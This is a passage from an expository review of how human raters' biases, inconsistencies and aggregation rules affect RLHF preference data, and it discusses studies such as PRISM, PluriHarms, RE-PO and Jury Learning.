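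This is weak evidence that such transfer doesn't happen. The model had only half a billion parameters, 600 pairs is very little data, and the opinions already in the model could easily have outweighed anything in the ratings. With only one model per country, a difference between two models could be due to luck in training. The researchers also removed political conversations, which ordinary training data would include and whose ratings are the most likely to reflect national opinions. They call the work preliminary, and the forum's automatic filter rejected their post under a rule against relying on AI to write, which is another reason for caution.

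### Recruiting raters by quota

If it matters who rates, a developer could set quotas so that the raters match the population. This is practical on a large scale, even for political party. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes recruiting 23,404 people in Britain and the United States by location, age, ethnicity and party to compare 28 models.

A common objection is that demographic categories poorly predict how any particular person will rate. Orlikowski and colleagues' *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that individuals resemble their group's average. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), the study found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did little to predict ratings of hate speech. Ali and colleagues' data fit this finding, since people from the same group often disagreed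 with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of their six groups.

The evidence is mixed. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig, Abebe and Klein improved predictions of individual ratings by 10% when they added raters' demographics, by about 10% when they used raters' survey answers instead, and by 22% when they used both. The type of task probably matters too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that group differences show up mainly in socially charged tasks and are inconsistent in tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

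Quotas may be useful even if the objection is right about individuals, because a characteristic that hardly predicts individual ratings can still have a large effect on the model. Suppose 60% of one group prefers answer A, and the other group is split 50-50. In an evenly mixed panel, group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in choices, so it barely helps predict what a rater will choose. But the model learns from the overall share of raters who prefer each answer. As in the pumpkin example, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a model trained on the first group's ratings would give answer A 98% of the time, while one trained on the second group's would give it 50% of the time.

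The objection applies more strongly to quotas that treat each characteristic separately, as they usually do. In one dataset of hate-speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of age or ideology alone, but a strong effect of the two together. Among conservatives, older people gave lower ratings than younger people, while among liberals they gave higher ones. A panel could have the right share of older people and the right share of conservatives but hardly any older conservatives. Quotas for every combination would fix this, but just five age bands, five political positions and four ethnic groups make 100 combinations.

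Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery with quotas to draw a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters in PRISM, so that the panel roughly matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained one Llama model on the panel's ratings and another on all the raters' ratings. GPT-5.2 compared the two models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. The model trained on the panel's ratings won 61.8% of the comparisons.

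That result is encouraging, but quotas may not explain it. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's ratings, weighted by each rater's chance of being drawn for the panel. They prove that this gives the same training objective as the panel does on average over many lotteries. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time, but it should have done about as well as the panel's model if representing the population were what mattered.

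The panel's model also had far less data, 5,737 preference pairs compared with 57,750, and trained on them about 20 times instead of twice. The second-best model also came from a small group, 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had chosen to represent the United States. When the researchers shortened the training of both small-panel models, the order stayed the same, so extra training is an unlikely explanation. But none of the five models in the main comparison was trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which would have been the obvious check.

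The panel shows how loosely quotas can be connected to opinions. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A British rater could take an American place if their age, religion, job and other characteristics fit. The panel had no quota for politics. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values".

A developer could instead recruit by attitude, for example by asking how much people care about protecting the vulnerable or whether they think toxic comments online are a serious problem. Such questions might predict ratings better than age or gender. In another of Maurer and colleagues' datasets, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the rater minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed, but asking those questions is close to asking for the rating itself. The more closely an attitude predicts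 the ratings, the more a developer who sets a quota for it is choosing the ratings in advance. A developer could avoid this by matching the quota to the public's attitudes, but someone would first have to survey them.

Maurer and colleagues suggest matching raters to the material. For instance, many women of different backgrounds could rate answers containing slurs against women, while a smaller or less varied panel rates uncontroversial answers. This would cost less than having a large representative panel rate every answer. But the developer would need to know beforehand which answers divide which groups, and would still have to decide how much weight to give the women's ratings when other raters disagree. Matching raters would also not correct a bias that all the groups share, such as the hostility to Communists in 1954.

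## Raters who contradict their own earlier ratings

Some raters may have no opinion about the answers they score, although choosing raters by quota assumes that they all do. One rater in PRISM, the dataset from which Sana and colleagues drew their panel, scored the same reply to "Hello" three times. The reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the rater gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, so it is hard to say which score a model should learn from.

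Ghafouri and colleagues found this case while searching PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, for raters who contradict themselves. They argue that developers should ask whether a rating reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's. That seems right in principle, but their figures are weaker evidence than they look because several measure something other than a person changing their mind.

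### Opinions that form when someone asks

Survey researchers found this problem long before RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. People may do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option, which raters don't have when a task requires them to choose.

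In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different case, in which people do care about the question but construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences depend on how someone asks. In experiments Slovic had run with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had turned down. If the same happens with a model's answers, a developer who asks raters for scores will get different preference pairs from one who asks for choices. The survey question about Communist reporters is another example, since approval depended on which question came first.

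A contradiction doesn't prove that a rater has no preference, because the choice formula already allows for contradictions. If a rater picks answer A with probability p each time, two independent ratings of the same pair agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater who behaves exactly as assumed in RLHF picks A with probability p = 0.73. If that rater judged the same pair twice, the two ratings would contradict each other about 39% of the time, even though the rater clearly leans towards A.

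Ghafouri and colleagues think it is reasonable to train on the ratings of someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts. They worry more about raters with no preference, and about raters whose answers depend on wording or order. Raters with no preference do limited damage if they choose at random. Suppose 30% of ratings are random and the rest favour A by 80-20. A still wins 71-29, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Wording is more of a problem because a phrase that alarms one rater may alarm others, and the reward model can then learn to react to the phrase.

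### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and suggest ways to tell them apart:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Show the same item again later | Drop the rating or count it for less |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot | Show the same content in different words | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
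| Measurement artifact | Confusion, haste or the design of the task | Change the order of presentation | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps an unsettled one | All of the above, plus a comparison with the rater's answers on related items | Train on it |

All these checks detect contradictions within one person's ratings, so they provide little evidence about group bias or shared bias. For example, a rater in 1954 who marked down every answer sympathetic to Communists would have passed them all.

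Raters who are consistent with themselves can still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were, and their judgments were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed. But agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha. Perhaps each rater had a stable but different idea of similarity.

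### Similar prompts with different scores

For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people score 150 prompts, rather than a model's answers, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart:

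| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

In the most extreme case, one rater scored two PluriHarms prompts 100 and 0, though both asked for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The first mentioned overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

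But similar prompts are not always equally harmful. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of them equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to get a higher score, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of children abusing a cat. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the rater gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected.

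For the equivalent prompts, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. For the others, ratings moved in the wrong direction by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons. Together these are 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%.

Even these figures depend on one researcher's judgment about which prompts were equivalent. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group saw a difference between them. The second prompt also mentions maximising power output, which may sound less like sabotage. Li and colleagues also built the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each request at different levels of harm, then keeping at most two. If two similar prompts came from the same request, they were meant to differ in harm.

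The PRISM figure has a similar weakness. In about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two answers were not identical, so the rater may have had a reason for scoring them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool, since their robustness check lists almost 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently.

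### Identical answers with different scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. This left 44 pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. They assigned each to one of their four types:

| Type | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | Correct answer about burying a geocache | 89, 15 |
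| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | Answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63, 85 |

They made these assignments by judgment and acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Part of their test for a non-attitude was whether they could think of any plausible preference about the content. All 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk came out as non-attitudes, which they treat as support for their categories, but their test made this result likely. Only four of the 44 pairs involved contested values, and they classed none of those as non-attitudes. So the evidence that raters have no opinion comes from small talk and simple facts, while the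 argument is mainly about value judgments.

The 44 pairs also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because all of them were at least 15 points apart to begin with. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) give a better idea in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, where they looked at cases in which someone's opening message got identical answers, usually from two closely related models. (By coincidence, there were 44 of these too.) Most people scored the two answers almost the same, with a median gap of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. Different people rating an identical exchange disagreed much more, with an average gap of 35 points between the highest and lowest scores.

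Many of Ghafouri and colleagues' repeats may have happened at the same time. In PRISM, the answers to the opening message come from different models, but after that, participants see two answers from the same model side by side. A search for identical answers from one model will therefore mostly find these later pairs. One of the published examples is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which is unlikely to be an opening message.

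Raters had to choose one of the two answers before continuing, so a rater who saw identical answers might have moved the sliders apart just to mark a choice. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across PRISM, raters gave the answers they chose an average of 81.7 and the rest 54.1, while a language model's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. If the forced choice explains many of the 44 pairs, the raters may have known that the answers were equal. The fault would then lie in the task, and the developer should allow ties instead of dropping the raters.

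### Repeats on different days

When studies repeat a question on another day, a moderate share of answers change. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6-20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people about kidney patients ten times over two weeks and found that their answers to controversial cases changed about 10-18% of the time.

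*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test that is closer to RLHF. Ten people compared pairs of a model's answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is what the formula above gives for raters who pick one particular answer in a pair 80% of the time. When their first preference was only slight, they chose the same answer again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on pairs for which the rater had called one answer "much better". This filter is easy to apply and removes weak preferences without removing any raters, but it also discards most of what a developer could learn about close calls.

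A changed answer isn't always a mistake. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier choices better evidence of what they think, or practice may have helped them settle on what mattered, which would favor the later ones. Models trained on these choices can't distinguish fatigue from learning, and the models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

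Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons may not be reliable either, since people sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

### Lower harm scores from less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' contradictions in PluriHarms do not average out, as random ones mostly would. When they split the raters in half by consistency, the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower.

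They then simulated panels of five raters, in which the majority decided whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's decision on 18.6% of prompts.

However, their measure of inconsistency in this analysis uses each rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than for repeated or equivalent prompts. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores, and a low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices the differences can look inconsistent.

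Suppose a theme has six prompts, all at least somewhat harmful. A strict rater scores all six 100. A lenient rater scores the worst three 100 and the other three 0, and across the whole dataset gives 100 to a fifth of the prompts and 0 to the rest. The strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.9, even though both would give exactly the same scores if asked again.

In this invented example, the link between leniency and inconsistency comes entirely from how the two raters use the scale. The same could be true of the real correlation, which is strong (−0.65). One test would be whether raters with high ratios also contradict themselves when they see the same prompt twice, but no PluriHarms rater saw a prompt more than once.

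The 18.6% also needs care because it seems to add two separate results. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together, these make 28 flips, or 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half flipped only the 17, or about 11%. That is still a large effect, but PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, for which a small shift in scores can change the majority verdict.

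Dropping the less consistent half of the raters makes the panel stricter and flips some verdicts, but the data don't show that the stricter verdicts are better. If the lenient raters share a considered view that fewer prompts are harmful, a developer who drops them would remove a legitimate minority opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves a reward model, and they call it an open question.

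A developer couldn't avoid these raters by screening for background. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from age, gender, race, education, income, politics and several psychological measures, and found no clear effect among 97 raters, although small effects are still possible. The ratio showed over four times as much variation between prompt themes as between raters. Background was related to the harm scores themselves, as Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, but raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in those scores. If the ratio measures inconsistency at all, a developer would probably do better to rewrite the questions on difficult themes than to change who answers them.

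### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and because they depend on the content and wording. But someone who passes an attention check can still rate a reply to "Hello" carelessly.

Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability and weighting their ratings accordingly. They answer that the four types need different treatment, which is their most convincing reply. A reliability estimate might show that a rater is erratic, but it wouldn't show that the question was ambiguous or that the rater needed a way to mark a tie.

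They also think checking is affordable, since repeating 5% of the items in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between a rating and its repeat. That many repeats should be enough to estimate how consistent a whole dataset is, but it is too few to judge individual raters. A rater who would agree with themselves 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats, so a developer who filtered on such scores would lose some good raters by chance.

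To the objection that the problem may be rare or have little effect on finished models, they concede that both questions remain open.

### Stress that could shift raters together

A rater's judgment might also change with working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical help. They say they have no direct evidence of this in people who compare models' answers. Their case rests on evidence from related jobs, mainly content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented disturbing material, high workloads, low pay and little psychological support. The same people may do both kinds of work, and some preference tasks also involve material about abuse or self-harm.

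Suppose stress raises the share of raters who prefer the comforting answer from 50% to 65%, and a fifth of all ratings come from people under stress. Raters would then prefer the comforting answer in 53% of all comparisons. Training could enlarge that lead, as in the "estate tax" example, where 53% became 92%. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not change the 53%.

Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same group. Together they provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters.

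Repeating items could miss this bias, because a rater who is equally stressed both times may give the same answer twice. The most direct test would be whether raters favor comforting answers more as they read more distressing material, but companies keep the necessary records private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore plan to audit models from the outside. They would give each model 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness, some neutral, and some on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, and measure how soon and how strongly its answers validate the user's feelings. They expect the effects of rater stress to appear mostly on the distressing prompts, whereas a model with a generally warm style should be warm on all of them. But a company could also have deliberately trained its model to comfort people in distress, so the pattern wouldn't show that stressed raters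 caused it.

Their planned pilot can't settle the matter either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, but GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of those stages. They intend the pilot to test whether the measurements work. To test the hypothesis itself, they suggest comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. That experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

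## Ways of combining several raters

Even rested and consistent raters will disagree, so a developer needs a rule for turning their answers into one training signal. A majority vote counts every rater equally and discards the minority's answers. Other rules give more weight to raters who seem reliable, or keep some record of what the minority thought.

### Asking raters to take sides

González Barman and colleagues argue that disagreement is often a sign that a question is complex or ambiguous, and that averaging it away leaves only a "pseudo consensus". They draw on the philosophy of science. In 1990 Helen Longino argued that people produce knowledge together, so its quality depends on how they organise the work and handle one another's values. In 2009 Heather Douglas argued that science cannot be free of moral and political values but can still be objective in other senses. One person can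 take a position balanced across a range of values, or people with different values can reach a result through open discussion.

González Barman and colleagues suggest that developers might ask some raters to judge from a liberal point of view and others from a leftist or conservative one, instead of asking every rater to be balanced. The raters would pull the model in different directions, which could act as checks and balances. The suggestion takes up a few sentences in a philosophy paper, and no experiment supports it yet.

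Having raters judge from opposing political sides would not necessarily make a model neutral. Suppose half the raters judge as liberals and always choose "estate tax", while the other half judge as conservatives and always choose "death tax". The reward model learns to score the two terms equally, so training does not change the odds of each term. A model that said "estate tax" in 90% of its answers before training would still do so afterwards. The developer would at least know which side each rating came from, and could look for answers that both sides accept. But raters playing a part might exaggerate it, and comparing left with right reveals only biases on which the two sides differ. It would have missed a bias shared by both sides in 1954, when most liberals and most conservatives would have fired a Communist lecturer.

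The instructions can also determine how an output is rated before the raters see it. González Barman and colleagues found that one example of potentially harmful output in OpenAI's instruction sheet for InstructGPT was a sentence saying that Stalin had good reason to believe his enemies were plotting against him. A left-wing rater and a right-wing rater who both follow that sheet will mark the sentence the same way. This is one reason González Barman and colleagues want a panel with varied values to write the instructions and monitor how raters apply them.

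González Barman and colleagues don't want racist or sexist values to guide the ratings, so someone must decide which values to exclude. They propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum standard because many countries already accept it, at least on paper. This standard might have helped in 1954, since the Declaration, adopted in 1948, forbids discrimination by political opinion. But it also denies anyone a right to destroy the freedoms it lists, and many Americans would have said that Communists were trying to do that. González Barman and colleagues admit that they haven't solved this problem.

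### Reliability in a game that keeps score

González Barman and colleagues also recommend experimenting with giving more weight to expert and trustworthy raters. They cite *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) as evidence that a diverse group can improve training. However, the raters in that experiment were all simulated and differed only in skill.

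Eight simulated raters taught a program to play a small version of Pac-Man by calling its moves right or wrong. Each rater had a fixed chance C, between 0.2 and 0.9, of giving correct feedback, and the program had to estimate each rater's C as it played.

It starts by assuming that C is 0.5. From its own experience of the game and the rater's feedback, it estimates the probability P that a given move is the best one. It then updates C to the share of feedback that was probably correct:

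C = (P × approvals + (1 − P) × disapprovals) / (approvals + disapprovals)

If P is 0.9 and the rater approved the move six times and disapproved twice, C becomes (5.4 + 0.2)/8 = 0.70. The program repeats these two steps until C stops changing and averages the results over the situations it meets in play.

Yamagata and colleagues combine the raters by multiplying the probabilities from each one. For a choice between two moves, this is the same as giving each rater's vote a weight of ln(C/(1 − C)), where C is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right half the time gets zero. A rater who is right only 20% of the time gets −1.4, so the program counts that rater's vote as support for the other move and learns as much from it as from the vote of someone who is right 80% of the time.

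The estimates converged on the true values. The program learned faster than it did without feedback, and faster than it did when it assumed that every rater was right 80% of the time. But in Pac-Man, clearing the board earns 500 points and getting caught by a ghost loses 500, so the program has evidence about good moves that doesn't come from the raters. It could use that evidence to identify one good rater among seven bad ones. Answers about the estate tax don't earn points, so a program learning to write them would have no such score to check its raters against.

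### Reliability inferred from agreement

Even without a score, a developer can estimate raters' reliability from how often they agree. *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*, a post on a statistics blog, traces this idea to a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Their raters were doctors who read medical records to judge, for instance, whether a patient smoked. The model treats the true answers as unknown and searches for the combination of answers and rater accuracies that best explains the ratings.

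Raters' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree, without knowing any of the correct answers. If two raters make independent mistakes and are right with probabilities p and q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% for the three raters, respectively, fit these figures exactly.

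But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% also fit the agreement rates exactly, because two raters agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that most raters are usually right.

A shared bias violates that assumption. In 1954 the raters who wanted the lecturer dismissed would have agreed with one another, and the method would have counted their agreement as competence. If a rater who preferred the balanced answers matched the inferred truth only 30% of the time, that rater's weight would be ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and each vote for a balanced answer would count as evidence against that answer. Reversing bad advice works in Pac-Man because the points show whose advice is bad, but here it would count a correct dissenter's votes as support for the majority's mistake.

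Recent methods for language models have the same problem. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) extend Dawid and Skene's approach to raters who can also declare a tie. They estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is A, B or a tie, then give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. A 3-2 vote can count little more than half as much as a 5-0 vote. They report better results than standard methods, and this weighting makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness. But it gives full weight to unanimous choices, where a shared bias is hardest to see.

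Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let the model in training help to judge its raters. If the model currently gives a rater's choice a probability p of being better, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, then the choice is correct with probability

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The rater's new reliability is the average of w over all their choices. Suppose a dissenter starts with a reliability of 0.8, but the model has learned from everyone else to give the dissenter's choices only a 10% chance of being right. Then w is 0.31, so training pushes the model away from those choices more than towards them. If all the dissenter's ratings are like this, their reliability also falls to 0.31, and on the next pass w drops to 0.05.

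The method raised win rates on a standard benchmark by up to 7 percentage points, so removing suspect labels seems to help with ordinary errors. Cao and colleagues also prove that it finds each rater's true reliability under ideal conditions. One condition is that the model's preferences already match the true ones, which a bias shared by the raters prevents.

Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in an anthropology journal in 1986, partly addresses this problem. According to the blog post, it drops the assumption that all raters share one truth and allows for several groups, each with its own consensus. If raters split over "estate tax" and "death tax", a developer could estimate reliability within each group, and a Republican would not look careless for disagreeing with Democrats. But the theory doesn't determine which group a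 model should follow, and a lone dissenter has no group to be compared with.

Developers can also weight raters by how consistent their own judgments are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing each rater's weight on four checks for contradictions. A developer could average a rater's scores on the four checks or use only the lowest. A rater who scores 0.9 on three checks and 0.5 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.8 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. Either rule would let raters who consistently disagree with the others keep full weight, but it would do the same for raters who are consistently biased.

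### Votes that ignore how much people care

Equal weights create a different problem, because the majority's preferences can harm a minority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

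For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 point and 40% prefer answer B by 10 points. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. But if each rater only picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60-40. Training could then raise A's share to 98%, as with the hedging answer about the pumpkin.

If the minority preferred B by only 0.1 points, the labels would look the same, but A really would be better on average, by 0.56 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Standard training ranks the answers correctly when hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same way, but income doesn't affect all college advice equally.

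Hesitant raters can improve the result. If raters follow the choice formula with β = 1, the 60% who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. A's share of the vote falls to 44%, and B wins. With β = 2, the majority makes fewer mistakes and A wins again, with 53%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a result that fits this pattern. If each rater's benefits range from 0 to 1 and β is 1, the best answer can have at most 1.17 times the average benefit of the answer that standard training favours, compared with at most 25 times when β is 10.

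Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all the pairings, red gets 7 votes, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so the reward model would rank red first even though a majority prefers blue to both other colours.

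Red may be a decent compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without green, blue would win 3-2, so the winner can depend on which other answers the raters saw. Raters can also gain by ranking dishonestly. If two of blue's three supporters falsely ranked red last, red would drop to 5 wins and blue would come first.

A developer could ask raters for scores instead of choices, since a model fitted to scores by ordinary regression does learn the average benefit. But scoring only works if 10 points from one rater mean the same as 10 points from another, and it gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

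### Reward models that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that raters prefer A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that raters would probably disagree about the answer. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

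The developer can then train a model to avoid answers that some raters would hate. Suppose the scores for two answers are normally distributed and both average 1 point, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first answer and 3 for the second. The 1st percentile is about 0.5 for the first and −6 for the second, so a cautious rule that compares these low scores strongly favours the first.

The researchers tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They hid from the reward models which instruction the raters had followed. They then used jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

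| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of fixed scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of fixed scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores helped only when the researchers also applied the cautious rule. They tested only the reward models, so we don't yet know whether a model trained this way would resist jailbreaks.

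A developer could also use the spread to notice that raters were following different standards, without knowing who any of them were. In the version with averages and spreads, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

But the spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, and the cautious rule gives a veto to anyone with a strong dislike, justified or not. If a minority hated a true statement about the climate, the rule would steer the model away from it. Nearly everyone in 1954 would have disliked a defence of the Communist lecturer, so it would have received a low score with a narrow spread, which would have given no sign of a problem.

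### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the developer decide whose opinions count. Their dataset includes 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280, and the raters' age, race, gender, politics and other characteristics. When the ratings are reduced to toxic or not toxic, two raters disagree about a comment 36% of the time.

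Their system predicts how each rater in the pool would judge a new comment. It bases each prediction on the comment's text and what it has learned about the rater and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer specifies a jury of, say, six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

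The predictions missed individual jurors' ratings by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

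These figures show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since there was no agreed answer to compare them with. The jurors' responses are also predictions, and some groups have few members to learn from. Gordon and colleagues note that taking the middle result protects against errors in predicting a few jurors but works less well against errors that affect most of them.

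A similar system could in principle score a chatbot's answers. For the question about inheritance, a developer could seat a jury of six Democrats and six Republicans, and would learn that they split over "estate tax" and "death tax". The developer would then have to decide what to do about the split, instead of leaving that decision to whoever signed up as a rater. A developer in 1954 could have chosen a jury less hostile to Communists, but only if the pool included people who were less hostile and the developer had thought to look for them.

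### An AI judge of human bias

Horter and colleagues adjust the weight of each comparison instead of each rater. Their AI judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reliability of that choice becomes

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how much suspicion the developer tolerates and k sets how sharply β falls beyond that point. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. D depends on what the rater chose as well as on the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps nearly full weight.

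Separate values of β can overturn a biased majority, which a single β cannot do. If three raters choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer, the correct answer ranks higher when β for the correct choices is more than three times β for the biased ones.

Horter and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions designed to provoke mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy. The larger set, CogBias, covers 29 types of bias. The researchers varied how often their simulated raters chose the biased answer. These are the shares of correct answers after training on CogBias:

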